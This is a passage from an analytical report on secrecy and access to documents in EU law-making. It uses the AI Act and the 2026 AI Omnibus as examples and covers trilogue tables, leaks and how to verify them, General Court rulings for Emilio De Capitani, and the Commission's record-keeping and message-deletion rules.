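| 21 February to 21 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 30 |

Parliament extended the deadline in all four cases and called each extension exceptional. The size of the batches cannot be the only reason, because De Capitani's request of May 2025 produced 60 documents, while the reply to his request of February 2026 covered only five laws and took longer.

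A narrower request might have been somewhat faster. If someone had asked for only the Omnibus table on 27 March 2026, the day after the first trilogue, and waited 30 days, the shortest wait listed above, they would have received it around 26 April, two days before the second trilogue. But it would have been the 26 March version, from before the technical meetings that settled most of the text. To get a current table, a requester would have to ask for each new version and get an answer within days.

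Parliament could avoid the problem by publishing each table when the negotiators meet. In its March 2026 resolution, it called for access to four-column documents, agendas and trilogue minutes, and said that it should lead by example. Three months later, De Capitani was still writing that neither Parliament nor the Council had published anything official about the latest trilogues. His requests have a lasting benefit because Parliament puts the released tables on its public register, though for many laws that archive seems to depend on him alone.

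### Leaks

Journalists got newer texts without filing any requests. A few days before the second AI Act trilogue, Agence Europe obtained a Council paper dated 10 July 2023. According to its article *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*, the presidency was asking governments whether they could be flexible on support for innovation and on assessing AI systems' effects on fundamental rights. Vranken asked for the latest table a week later and was referred to one older than this paper.

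The Council may have officially released some material at about the same time. Holistic AI's *Council of the European Union Publishes Key Priorities*, a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, describes a partly redacted summary of the technical talks, with the priorities for the second trilogue. If the post is accurate, the Council can publish at least some of this material while negotiations continue.

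The gap was wider in 2026. Agence Europe consulted the Omnibus table of 15 April before the second trilogue. The table attached to the leaked Council of the European Union note of 17 April is time-stamped 13:09 that day and covers the results of a technical meeting the day before. Parliament did not release its tables for the two later trilogues until July at the earliest.

The leaked note also shows where the Council might compromise, which a joint table never would. For example, the Commission's AI Office was to have exclusive power to supervise certain AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in if the Office did nothing, and the presidency asked governments whether they could accept this. A negotiator for Parliament who saw the note would have known which points to press. This is the best argument for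 keeping such papers secret during the talks. The two sides still reached a deal 20 days after the date of the note, although the leak may have affected what the Council had to concede.

Another copy of the table is on the website of vbw, a Bavarian business association. This version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is 228 pages long, labelled "Version for finalization" and time-stamped 20:07 on 8 May, the day after the deal. The file name suggests that the association attached it to a circular.

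A new recital in this copy, part of the law's explanatory introduction, would let the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The recital appears only in the table's fourth column, so none of the three institutions had proposed it in its opening position. In the April note, the presidency wanted the Commission to set these limits through implementing acts, which committees of national officials supervise. By 8 May, the text called for delegated acts, which Parliament can block. Parliament had apparently gained some control over how the Commission uses the power, but neither document shows what it gave in return, if anything.

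Leaked texts initially go to people with contacts or subscriptions. Agence Europe's articles are for subscribers, Schönherr is a commercial law firm, and vbw represents businesses. Some copies, including those from vbw and Table.Briefings, later become available for anyone to download. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, has also posted a restricted Council of the European Union document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which is an early compromise text of the AI Act. Whoever leaks a document chooses which one and when, often for reasons of their own. A legal right to documents is supposed to give people access that doesn't depend on those choices.

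### Checking whether a leak is genuine

Council papers on a bill usually share the bill's title, so the document number is the best way to tell them apart. The July 2023 paper, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), is numbered 11320/1/23 REV 1. An official record of the ambassadors' meeting on 14 July (Council of the European Union, 2023) lists the same number under the AI Act, with a note that the ambassadors prepared a revised mandate for the next trilogue, so a paper with that number and purpose existed.

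The Austrian Parliament's public list allows a similar check for the Omnibus. It gives the number of the table of 26 March 2026, WK 4547/26, even though the table itself was restricted. An outsider could also quote that number in an access-to-documents request, and officials would then have little reason to ask which document was meant.

A leaked text with a matching number could still have been altered, so it has to be checked against an official copy, if the institution ever releases one. The Council has released one for the 2021 text on Statewatch's site, and its first page has the same number, date and distribution codes. Both copies also give the same wrong reference for the Commission's proposal, 8115/20 instead of 8115/21. This is good evidence that they are the same document, although only a line-by-line comparison would rule out changes further on.

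The tables that De Capitani obtained in 2026 can also help test whether the leak is genuine. Rows that the negotiators had closed by 17 April should normally read the same in the leak and in the official table for 28 April. A difference might only mean that they had reopened the row, but many matches would be hard to explain if the leak were fake.

Even a genuine document can contain mistakes. The Council note of 17 April dates Parliament's vote on its position to 25 March, but the vote took place on 26 March.

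### How late the papers were

In the table below, the delay runs from the date of the text or trilogue, except for the trade department's papers, where it runs from the request. "After" means Parliament was still extending its deadline on that date, so the true delay was longer.

| Paper | Requested | Came out | Delay | Stage of the negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trade department papers on the AI Act | April 2023 | 28 August 2023 | About 4 months | Between the second and third trilogues |
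| More of the other four | April 2023 | September 2024 | About 17 months | Law in force |
| AI Act table for the October trilogue | 13 November 2023 | After 4 December 2023 | Over 41 days | Last trilogue imminent or over |
| AI Act table for the last trilogue | 19 December 2023 | After 18 January 2024 | Over 43 days | Deal reached |
| AI Omnibus table for 28 April | 15 June 2026 | After 6 July 2026 | Over 69 days | Final vote over |
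| AI Omnibus table for 6 May | 15 June 2026 | After 6 July 2026 | Over 61 days | Final vote over |
| Leaked AI Act paper of 10 July 2023 | No request | Before 18 July 2023 | Under 8 days | Before the second trilogue |
| Leaked AI Omnibus table of 15 April 2026 | No request | Before 28 April 2026 | Under 13 days | Before the second trilogue |

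## Court challenges to secrecy in EU law-making

An applicant who is still refused after both rounds of a request can take the institution to the General Court. Emilio De Capitani has done so in three cases about legislative papers and won the main point each time, against Parliament in 2018 and against the Council in 2023 and 2025. But by the time the judges ruled in each case, the institution had released the papers and the negotiations were over. The judgments mainly help later requests by settling which reasons for a refusal are lawful.

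### What an action for annulment can achieve

In this kind of lawsuit, called an action for annulment, the claimant asks the court to annul a decision because it breaches EU law. If the court agrees, the institution "must fill any legal vacuum", according to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* (2018). In an access case, the judges do not release the document themselves, so the institution must decide on the request again without relying on the reasons they rejected.

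Judges can read the disputed documents. The court ordered Parliament to give it the papers in May 2017, and gave the Council a similar order in March 2025. Applicants can hardly argue about how sensitive a document is when they have never seen it, so it helps that the judges can compare the institution's description with the text.

The Council's member governments can join either side in court, and several have opposed the level of secrecy it defended. Belgium, Finland and Sweden supported De Capitani against the Council in both 2023 and 2025, and the Netherlands did so in 2023. France supported the Council in 2025.

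The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. It must appeal within two months and ten days of receiving the judgment, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023). In another case against the Council, Martijn Nouwen used almost all of that time, appealing on 19 November 2025 against a judgment of 10 September, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-740/25 P* (2026).

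De Capitani also went to court in September 2025 because the Commission had not answered his confirmatory application for national plans to implement the EU's new migration laws (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 12 September 2025*, 2025).

The court will not order an institution to publish documents. De Capitani tried to get it to do so in the case that ended in 2025. The Council had sent him 27 working papers in full but had not put them on its public register, so anyone else who wanted them had to make their own request. He argued that this amounted to a decision not to publish, and asked the court to annul it.

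In *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), the General Court of the European Union dismissed that claim as inadmissible. Under Regulation 1049/2001, silence counts as a refusal only when an institution fails to answer a confirmatory application. The right of access does not include publication in the register, and the separate duty to make documents directly accessible applies only "as far as possible". The court added that De Capitani had never asked the Council to publish the papers. Another claimant could ask first, but would still face the court's main objection that an access request cannot force an institution to publish.

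### The papers in dispute

The 2018 case began when De Capitani asked Parliament for the tables of all ongoing trilogues. Parliament refused because there were so many, so he narrowed the request to justice, policing and data protection. Parliament then found seven tables and released five in full. It withheld the fourth column of the other two, which concerned Europol, the EU's police agency.

The 2023 case was about seven papers from a Council working party on a bill on tax transparency for multinational companies. They included governments' proposed amendments, a note on cross-referencing errors, and an invitation to a meeting. The newest was more than two years old when De Capitani asked for it.

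The papers in the 2025 case were two collections of governments' comments on migration bills. One bill was about managing asylum and migration, and the other about Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' and migrants' biometric data.

| Case | Requested | Papers released | Judgment | Request to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Capitani v Parliament (T-540/15) | 15 April 2015 | Late 2016 | 22 March 2018 | 35 months |
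| De Capitani v Council (T-163/21) | 15 October 2020 | 14 June 2021 | 25 January 2023 | 27 months |
| De Capitani v Council (T-590/23) | 6 March 2023 | 11–12 September 2024 | 29 October 2025 | 32 months |

In the first two cases, the institutions argued that the late release left the court with nothing to decide. If the judges had accepted this, an institution could have avoided every judgment by withholding its papers until the law was finished and then releasing them. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2018) rejected the argument because Parliament was very likely to refuse on the same ground again, and because De Capitani had wanted the tables while the negotiations were under way.

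In *De Capitani v Council* (2023), the General Court of the European Union applied the same reasoning to papers that the Council had released 13 days after a trilogue deal. The judges held that this was too late for a public debate because the Parliament and the Council usually adopt such deals without substantial changes. This reasoning lets a lawsuit continue after the papers are released, but it does not make up for the time the requester lost.

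### The test for refusing a legislative document

All three refusals relied on the exception for ongoing decision-making, in the first paragraph of Article 4(3) of the regulation. To use it, an institution has to establish that:

1. it has not yet taken the decision that the document relates to;
2. releasing this particular document would specifically and actually harm its decision-making;
3. the risk was reasonably foreseeable on the day of the refusal, and not purely hypothetical;
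4. the harm would be serious, for instance because release would have a substantial impact on the process.

In the 2023 case, the Council also argued that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh its need to protect the negotiations. The judges said the Council had confused two stages, because it had not yet shown that disclosure would cause any harm to weigh against that interest.

How much proof the institution needs is less clear. Under the court's general statement of the test, it does not have to submit evidence that the risk exists, as long as its decision contains "tangible elements" from which a reader can infer the risk. Yet the judges repeatedly rejected individual arguments for lack of tangible evidence, so the test seems stricter in practice than in the general statement.

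In the 2018 case, the Council and the Commission tried to avoid this test by asking the court to recognise a general presumption of non-disclosure for the fourth column during trilogues. Parliament agreed with them, but the judges refused. The EU courts had accepted such presumptions only for files in particular administrative or judicial proceedings, such as merger reviews, and never for legislation. Trilogues cover every field of EU law, and the treaty articles that the institutions cited did not support such a wide exemption.

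An institution also has to put its reasons in the refusal itself. In the 2025 case, France gave the court a much more detailed defence than the Council's decision contained. It said that the Eurodac paper contained sensitive security information about the database's limitations, and that hostile actors could use the papers to disrupt the negotiations. The judges disregarded these reasons because the Council had not given them to De Capitani, so the court never decided whether France was right.

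### The arguments for secrecy

Parliament's first argument was that police cooperation is a very sensitive subject. The judges replied that if this were enough, a whole field of EU law would escape the rules on openness. They found that the withheld column contained general rules on how to organise Europol, some notes inviting Parliament to reconsider an amendment, and several empty cells, but nothing about terrorism, police operations or data on individual people. The Council later made the same argument about multinational companies' taxes, and the court answered that the subject's great importance to the public was a reason for wider access. An institution therefore cannot withhold a paper on an AI bill just because AI is controversial or important.

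Parliament also feared that its negotiators would come under pressure from the public, national authorities and interest groups. An institution can lawfully refuse a request because of external pressure, but it has to establish that pressure "with certainty" and produce evidence that the pressure would substantially affect the decision. The judges found no sign of pressure beyond the reaction that any legislator should expect after proposing an amendment. They considered public comment on a provisional deal to be part of citizens' democratic rights.

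After the 2023 judgment, De Capitani also said in Agence Europe's *EU Council must grant access on request to documents* that only lobbyists have access to these negotiations, and he wondered whether hiding them from everyone else really protects the process. "Only" is an exaggeration, but the copies of AI Act and AI Omnibus texts that reached a law firm and a business association suggest he is partly right.

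A common reason for refusing to release papers is that they are preliminary and the public would mistake them for final positions. The judges answered that the exception applies only to undecided matters, so the fact that a matter is undecided cannot by itself prove harm. They added that people who ask for papers from an ongoing negotiation know that the text will change. They also thought any requester could understand the negotiators' principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

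The Council argued that working-party papers deserve more protection than trilogue tables because officials write them at a technical level, without political commitment. The court called this irrelevant because the officials have a mandate from their governments and express those governments' positions, even if they cannot adopt the Council's final one. This part of the 2023 judgment matters a lot for AI rules because it covers papers like the governments' comments on the AI Omnibus.

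The court's answer to the argument about mutual trust is weaker. Parliament said that the Council's presidency would share less with it if the fourth column became public, and the Council said that its members would stop speaking frankly to each other. The judges replied that the treaties oblige the institutions and the governments to cooperate sincerely. They added that negotiators accept that their positions may change, so disclosing those positions does not in itself undermine cooperation. This works as a legal argument, but a duty to cooperate does not stop a government from keeping a concession to itself. The institutions, however, had produced no evidence that openness harms bargaining.

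All three institutions also wanted "space to think". The judges quoted a 2011 resolution in which Parliament itself had described trilogues as a substantial phase of law-making, not a separate "space to think". They added that negotiators can still talk freely in preparatory meetings before anyone enters a compromise in the fourth column. This significantly limits the victory, because the right of access covers what negotiators write down, and they can keep their freest exchanges private by having them before they fill in the table.

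Parliament's last argument in the 2018 case was that the secrecy would be temporary. De Capitani told the court, without contradiction, that trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average. The judges noted that nobody knows in advance how long a negotiation will take, and that Parliament's reports back to its committees varied too much to substitute for access to the documents. A blanket refusal until the end of the talks would have amounted to the general presumption they had just rejected. The AI Omnibus trilogues took only six weeks, but even a refusal that short would have covered the entire period in which outsiders could have influenced the text.

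The argument for secrecy that has held up best is that governments need room to negotiate. In 2023 the Council told De Capitani that releasing the migration papers would reveal the "trade-offs and compromises requested or accepted by delegations" and weaken its position against Parliament. France added that the papers listed some governments' red lines and the points on which others were flexible. The Council also worried about governments that criticise its common position and later have to defend it while holding the presidency.

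The General Court rejected all these arguments as "general and abstract". After reading the papers, the judges concluded that the Council could have described their content and context without revealing any government's position. The court was mainly criticising how the Council explained its refusal, so a more specific refusal might succeed.

### Whether the exception should apply at all

De Capitani argued that institutions could no longer use the decision-making exception to withhold any legislative documents since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009. The treaty requires the Parliament and the Council to meet in public when they deal with draft laws, which he said made the exception obsolete for these documents.

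The court rejected the argument in 2023 and again in 2025. It said that the duty to meet in public applies to meetings, while a different paragraph of the same treaty article governs access to documents. That paragraph allows EU laws to limit access and does not exempt legislative papers from those limits. The judges also saw continuity between the old and new treaties, because the official explanations of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights refer to the 2001 regulation.

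The treaty's wording supports the court here, but requesters have to fight over each document as a result. De Capitani told Agence Europe in 2023 that he had "mixed feelings", because people would still have to ask for access. An absolute rule would have made it much harder for the Council to delay by writing a bad refusal and defending it for two years.

### The 2025 case as a timeline

| Date | What happened | Time since the request |
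|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2023 | De Capitani asked for 33 working papers | |
| 24 April 2023 | The Council finished replying, with 27 papers released in full, 3 in part and 3 refused | 7 weeks |
| 14 May 2023 | He filed a confirmatory application for two of the refused papers | 10 weeks |
| 14 July 2023 | The Council confirmed its refusal | 4 months |
| 14 May 2024 | Parliament and the Council adopted the migration laws | 14 months |
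| 11–12 September 2024 | The Council reclassified the two papers as public | 18 months |
| 3 April 2025 | The Council gave the papers to the judges | 25 months |
| 30 April 2025 | The court held a hearing | 26 months |
| 29 October 2025 | The court annulled the refusal | 32 months |

More than 27 of the 32 months came after the Council's final refusal, so faster replies from the institutions would not have helped much once the case was in court. De Capitani had argued that voters should know the governments' positions on migration before the European elections of June 2024, but the Council released the papers three months after the elections.

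Although De Capitani won, he had to pay half of his own legal costs because the court dismissed his claim about the register. In the 2023 case, the Council had to pay all of his costs.

At the same pace, a request for the AI Omnibus table made on 26 March 2026, the day of the first trilogue, would lead to a judgment in November 2028. By then, the law would have been in force for more than two years.

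### Papers that precede a proposal

Before it proposes a law, the Commission often writes an impact assessment, which compares the options and their likely effects. A board inside the Commission gives an opinion on the draft assessment. These papers can show that officials considered a stricter rule and dropped it. The trilogue table does not show this because it starts with the finished proposal.

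In April 2014, the Commission refused ClientEarth's request for two impact assessments on environmental law and the board's opinions on them. ClientEarth challenged the refusal in court and at first lost. The judges accepted a general presumption of non-disclosure for as long as the Commission had not decided on a proposal. The General Court of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *According to the General Court, impact assessments intended to guide the Commission* (2015), explains that early access could seriously undermine the Commission's decision-making.

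ClientEarth appealed, and in September 2018 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled both refusals (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-57/16 P / Judgment*, 2018). As the law firm Steptoe's *European Court of Justice Rules on Access to Documents* explains, the Court reasoned that impact assessments contain important elements of the legislative process, so the wider access to legislative documents applies to them. In the Court's view, citizens need to see them in time to comment on the options before the Commission chooses one. The Commission therefore has to show a specific, actual and reasonably foreseeable risk for these papers too.

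The Commission can still refuse to release such documents in an individual case if it shows serious harm, so ClientEarth (2018) went too far in announcing that the Commission "must make public" such documents. The judgment also rested partly on the environmental information in the papers, because the court reads the exceptions to disclosure even more strictly for such information. An assessment for an AI law would usually not benefit from that stricter reading, but it would be just as much a part of the legislative process.

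During the lawsuit, the Commission released the papers ClientEarth had requested. The final judgment came about four years and five months after the Commission refused the requests. For an AI law, the ruling would mainly help someone who cites it when requesting documents before the proposal is published.

### What the institutions changed

After the 2018 judgment, the fourth column of the trilogue tables became easier to get. Parliament now releases complete tables in response to De Capitani's standing requests. In 2018 the Council released six tables on a copyright law in full during the trilogues. In July 2020 it decided to publish more papers on its own initiative, including the negotiating mandates that the ambassadors approve. Neither institution began publishing the tables as the talks progressed.

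The Council also concluded that the ruling had a limit. In November 2020, a requester asked it for documents on the car emissions trilogues. The Council released one in full but removed parts of the fourth column from six others. The requester complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the unredacted versions.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the Council of the EU's refusal*, published in October 2021, the Council uses the same four-column template to track offers and compromises shared between the institutions and to record its private strategy. The six disputed versions were of the second kind and included the Council's red lines, possible concessions and instructions to the presidency. The Ombudsman accepted that the Council could withhold its strategy on points it was still negotiating, but said it should in principle also release that strategy once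 negotiators had provisionally settled the point concerned.

Her inquiry also found three shared tables that the Council had failed to identify when it answered the request. The Council released them after she proposed that it do so. Parliament had already released the same tables.

O'Reilly's distinction is sensible, because a fallback position is little use to a negotiator who has to publish it in advance. But it is her interpretation of the 2018 judgment, and the General Court has not ruled on instructions of this kind. The 2025 judgment leaves the question open, since the judges rejected a similar argument from the Council because the Council had not explained it sufficiently.

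Under this distinction, the Council could have withheld the fallback options it was considering in the leaked AI Omnibus note of April 2026, at least until the deal of 7 May. It would have found the attached table much harder to withhold if, as seems likely, the negotiators had already shared its contents.

The 2023 judgment had some immediate effect. That February, De Capitani cited it in a request for two weeks of working papers, *Access to WK documents linked to EU legislative procedures*, and AskTheEU marks the request as successful. His request of 6 March, *List WK documents (Feb16th until March 06th 2023)*, led to the 2025 case. That request included the four-column table on Eurodac. He seems to have received at least part of it, since it is not among the three papers that the Council refused entirely. The Council's quicker listing of working papers, in place since January 2025, also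 came after the 2023 judgment.

Yet the Council confirmed its refusal to release the two migration papers less than six months after losing the 2023 case, for reasons very similar to those the judges had just rejected. The Commission also kept using such arguments after the 2018 judgment, as O'Reilly's inquiry into three laws proposed in 2020 or 2021 showed.

A likely reason is that losing has few consequences for the institutions. They pay some legal fees, and the document is old by the time the case ends. *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, El Harch's commentary on the 2025 judgment, argues that the Council adjusted some practices after its defeats but kept its culture of secrecy. The Council's internal guidelines still apply the duty to meet in public only to formal meetings of ministers, which leaves out Coreper and the working parties. El Harch adds that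 the court can only review refusals document by document and cannot order changes to how the Council keeps or publishes its records.

The AI Omnibus trilogues took place months after the 2025 judgment, and Parliament still released the last two tables only after the final vote.

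## How institutions avoid creating, keeping or releasing records

De Capitani won his cases over documents that the institutions admitted they had. A requester is in a weaker position if officials never wrote anything down, or if they failed to register what they wrote or deleted it. Since December 2024 the Commission has also had a written list of documents that it presumes to be confidential.

### Records that nobody writes

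The right of access covers only existing documents. The rules annexed to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024) require European Commission officials to refuse a request if answering it would mean compiling information from several documents. Someone who asks for a list of every change that AI companies wanted in a bill can therefore expect a refusal unless an official has already made such a list, so it is better to ask for the companies' letters.

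Proposals prepared without the usual steps leave fewer records. The Commission's "Better Regulation" rules normally require a public consultation and an impact assessment, but the Commission can depart from them when a matter is urgent. The European Ombudsman examined such departures in three inquiries, one of which concerned the first "omnibus" package, which simplified companies' duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence. The Commission replied that its rules allow flexibility in urgent cases and that it had consulted extensively but informally, according to MLex's *EU Commission defends approach to sustainability simplification before Ombudsman* (2025). That may have produced good advice, but an informal consultation leaves only the notes that officials choose to take.

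In joint findings reported in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency or properly documented why it departed from its procedures. The Commission therefore had neither an impact assessment nor a proper record of why it did not write one. It accepted that it must record and explain such departures in future.

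These findings do not show how the Commission prepared the AI Omnibus. If it skipped the impact assessment, ClientEarth's 2018 court victory would be of little use to people studying that law, because the ruling only helps them get assessments that exist. They could still request the Commission's internal justification for not doing one.

### Unregistered messages

In May 2022 Matina Stevi, a journalist at The New York Times, asked the Commission for all text messages exchanged since January 2021 between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. The two had been in contact while the EU was buying Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission replied in July that it held no such documents. It confirmed this in November, and Stevi and her newspaper sued.

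When an institution says it does not have a document, the EU courts presume that this is true. The requester can rebut the presumption with "relevant and consistent" evidence that the institution had the document at some point. The institution must then plausibly explain why it cannot find it. In *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission* (T-36/23), the General Court (2025) found that the Commission had failed this test.

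Stevi had unusually good evidence of the texts because she had interviewed both Bourla and von der Leyen. Bourla had told her that they texted each other when they needed to discuss something. The Commission wrote to the court that it had "never denied" the exchange, but at the hearing its lawyers would neither confirm nor deny it, and suggested that the two might have texted to arrange calls.

Commission staff had looked through the files on the vaccine contracts and then asked von der Leyen's cabinet, her personal office. The Commission's lawyers did not know where the cabinet had looked, whether anyone had searched her phone, or whether anyone had asked her about the messages. They assumed she had since changed phones, but could not confirm that the contents of the old one had been transferred to the new one.

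The Commission's main defence was that the text messages did not meet its criteria for registration. Officials have to enter a document in its records system only if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or if it may require follow-up. The judges answered that the Commission had never explained how it concluded that messages exchanged during a vaccine purchase did not meet these criteria. They added that the lack of a registration does not by itself prove that the Commission held nothing.

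The court annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025, three years after the request. The judges wrote that nobody could know whether the messages still existed or, if they were gone, whether they had been deleted deliberately or automatically by a phone.

According to the European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, the ruling requires a more detailed explanation but does not question the registration policy. This is accurate, since the judges did not strike down the policy's criteria. But once a requester has shown that a message existed, the Commission now has to explain why the message was not worth keeping.

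Few requesters can prove that a document exists when an institution says it does not. Leino-Sandberg (2025), in *‘WARNING. Confidential documents. Not to be disclosed to anyone’ (Part 1)*, describes requesting legal advice on the EU's new approach to borrowing and being told that no such documents existed. She thinks this may well be true of the Council. She finds it unlikely that the Commission made such a large change without involving its lawyers, but she cannot prove that it involved them. Someone who suspects that a commissioner texted the head of an AI company during the Omnibus talks would have the same problem.

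Asking a different institution sometimes helps. Leino-Sandberg asked the Council for the internal guidelines of a committee of senior finance officials, which are formally Commission documents. The Council released them in full after a confirmatory application, although the Commission objected. This can work for papers that several institutions have received, but not for a text message on one person's phone.

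### Deleted messages

On 28 or 29 January 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sent von der Leyen a Signal message about the EU's trade negotiations with Mercosur, a group of South American countries. The journalist Alexander Fanta requested the message in *Macron's Mercosur text message to Von der Leyen* (Fanta, 2024). The Commission had registered his request by 31 January, so the message may still have been on her phone then.

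The Commission's central administration, the Secretariat-General, forwarded Fanta's request to von der Leyen's cabinet on 2 February. The cabinet did nothing with it for 15 months, and the Secretariat-General never sent a reminder, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, published in June 2026. Meanwhile, Fanta had received a notice that the Commission was working on his request and still consulting.

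He filed a confirmatory application in May 2025. In July the Commission confirmed that the message had existed, but said it could not retrieve it because von der Leyen's phone had Signal's "disappearing messages" feature switched on. It said it had not registered the message because Macron had only repeated a position France had already made known, which nobody can check without the message.

Anjinho, the Ombudsman, could not establish whether the phone had deleted the message before or after Fanta asked for it. The Commission refused to say how long messages stayed on the phone, citing security. It also argued that Fanta had left his request "dormant" by not contesting its silence sooner. Anjinho rejected this because an institution has to answer a request even if the answer is late. She found maladministration in how the Commission handled the request, not in the deletion.

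Fanta also saw a contradiction in the Commission's position. If they may use messaging apps only for unimportant information, a leak would do little damage, so officials have little need to delete the messages. He has a point, although a message can be too minor to archive and still be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Anjinho suggested that the Commission preserve any document from the moment someone requests it until all challenges are over. This would have protected the Mercosur message if it was still on the phone by then. She also suggested keeping messages about EU policy between commissioners and ministers or heads of state or government for a reasonable time. That would not cover messages from company executives, such as the ones Stevi wanted. The Commission sent its reply on 25 August 2026, and the European Ombudsman (2026) published it in September.

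In another case from 2026, someone asked the Commission for von der Leyen's messages to other leaders in a group chat called the "Washington Group", and asked it to preserve them. The Commission refused access in May, citing international relations, but didn't say whether it held the messages, so the requester had no denial to disprove. Anjinho opened an inquiry in June, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*.

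### The Commission's rules of December 2024

The Commission's current rules on access to documents, adopted on 4 December 2024, determine which documents it keeps and which requests it accepts.

Only EU citizens, and people and organisations based in a member state, now count as applicants. Regulation 1049/2001 allows the institutions to accept requests from elsewhere, but the new rules do not provide for this. Applicants must also give their name, country and postal address. An American researcher studying the AI Act would need a colleague in the EU to file the request. This is more of a nuisance than a barrier, because the Commission must treat anything it releases to one person as public.

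The definition of a document "held" by the Commission matters more. It covers two groups:

- documents that officials have registered;
- other work documents created in an application that the Commission owns and controls, and stored on its devices or cloud service.

Because the Commission does not own Signal, an unregistered Signal message seems to fall outside the definition even while it is still on a commissioner's work phone. It is doubtful that a court would accept this reading after the Pfizer judgment, in which the judges ruled that non-registration was not a sufficient answer.

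The rules also list material that officials do not have to register, including successive drafts of a legislative proposal or an impact assessment, and informal exchanges between staff. In an earlier case, the Commission told someone who had requested drafts of a law on construction products that it held no matching documents, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with two requests*.

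Unregistered emails disappear from Commission mailboxes after six months. An email sent on 12 November 2025, a week before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, would have disappeared by mid-May 2026, days after the political deal. Staff may not use text messages for important information unless their work strictly requires it, and they must follow the Commission's security advice on automatic deletion when using messaging apps.

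### Documents presumed to be confidential

The new rules list 11 classes of documents covered by a general presumption of non-disclosure. Applicants can overcome this presumption only by showing an overriding public interest. The list includes opinions of the Commission's Legal Service, files from ongoing court cases, and files from competition cases and from procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main laws on large online platforms.

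The entry on competition and platform cases ends with "comparable administrative procedures". It does not mention the AI Act, but the Commission could argue that the phrase covers its investigations of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the rules, proceedings count as ongoing until nobody can challenge the final decision in court, which can take years.

Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes how such a presumption works in practice. In 2024 the campaign group asked for papers on mergers, including submissions by lobbying firms and consultancies working for large technology companies. The Commission refused to release any of them, not even papers about the group's own correspondence with the Commission.

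An internal briefing note from November 2024, which Privacy International quotes, defends the list as "codifying" presumptions that the courts had already accepted. That is a fair description of much of the list, including merger control, state aid and infringement proceedings, but Privacy International found no judgment that extends a presumption to the two platform laws. It also quotes internal guidance under which the Commission refuses some classes of documents without examining them individually, even though the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption for them.

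The Commission's case is weakest on legal advice. The list covers all Legal Service opinions, including those about new laws, but Leino-Sandberg points out that the courts presume the public should see legal advice on legislation. A requester who wants the Legal Service's view on part of an AI bill should cite that case law, because the Commission's internal rules cannot override the regulation.

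The rules have some advantages for requesters. The Commission's May 2025 report, reproduced by EU Monitor, says the rules make its policy clearer and more predictable. They also commit the Commission to publishing minutes of meetings that commissioners, their cabinets and senior managers hold with lobbyists.

A law can also make information confidential. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed nearly identical amendments to EU rules on the energy efficiency of data centres, to keep each centre's environmental data secret. The Commission copied the text almost word for word, according to an investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe that Privacy International cites.

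### The lawsuit against the rules

ClientEarth first asked the Commission itself to review the rules, filing its *Request for Internal Review under Title IV of the Aarhus Regulation* in January 2025.

EU law lets environmental groups demand such a review when they think a measure breaches environmental law. The Commission stood by its rules on 10 July 2025, and ClientEarth took the Commission to the General Court on 22 September, according to ClientEarth (2025). Several civil society groups, academics and De Capitani have brought a separate challenge.

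ClientEarth objects to the limits on who may apply, the definition of a document held, the exemptions from registration, the automatic deletion of messages, and the presumption for legal opinions. Its request for review did not contest the entry on competition and platform cases, probably the one that matters most for AI companies. It did contest the burden of proof on applicants and the long definition of "ongoing", which also affect that entry.

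One of ClientEarth's arguments again overstates the 2018 judgment. ClientEarth says the Court of Justice found it unlawful to publish impact assessments only alongside the proposal, as the new rules provide, but the case was about the refusal of a request for documents.

The General Court had not issued a judgment on the rules by June 2026. Anjinho said then that she would not take a position on them until the court ruled, but would keep checking individual refusals against the regulation.

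### Policy or carelessness

The Commission issued the rules 19 days after the hearing in the Pfizer case on 15 November 2024, and five months before the judgment. They therefore cannot be a response to the ruling, although Privacy International describes them that way in one passage. They may have been a response to the hearing, but the Commission is unlikely to have written a 41-page decision in 19 days. It had already advised using disappearing messages in a 2022 guide called "Checklist for improving signal security", according to Heise's *Signal Messenger*, and one of the stated reasons was to reduce the risk of leaks.

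Automatic deletion is therefore a deliberate policy, but no one has shown that the Commission introduced it to defeat access requests, or that a person picked out the Pfizer or Mercosur messages for deletion. The 15 months that Fanta's request spent in the cabinet look more like carelessness. The team that received it also handled a lot of other correspondence, and Anjinho proposed a dedicated mailbox, a tracking system and automatic reminders as remedies.

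Leino-Sandberg takes a harsher view, writing that the Commission's policy aims "to make timely and informed debate impossible". Anjinho, who has inspected some of the files, said in December 2025 that the Commission was "committed" to its transparency obligations, according to Euronews (2025). The evidence supports a view between these two. In December 2024, soon after a court hearing at which it could not explain what had happened to its president's messages, the Commission still wrote automatic deletion into its rules without adding a duty to preserve messages that someone has requested.

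## What the EU lobbying register and meeting lists show

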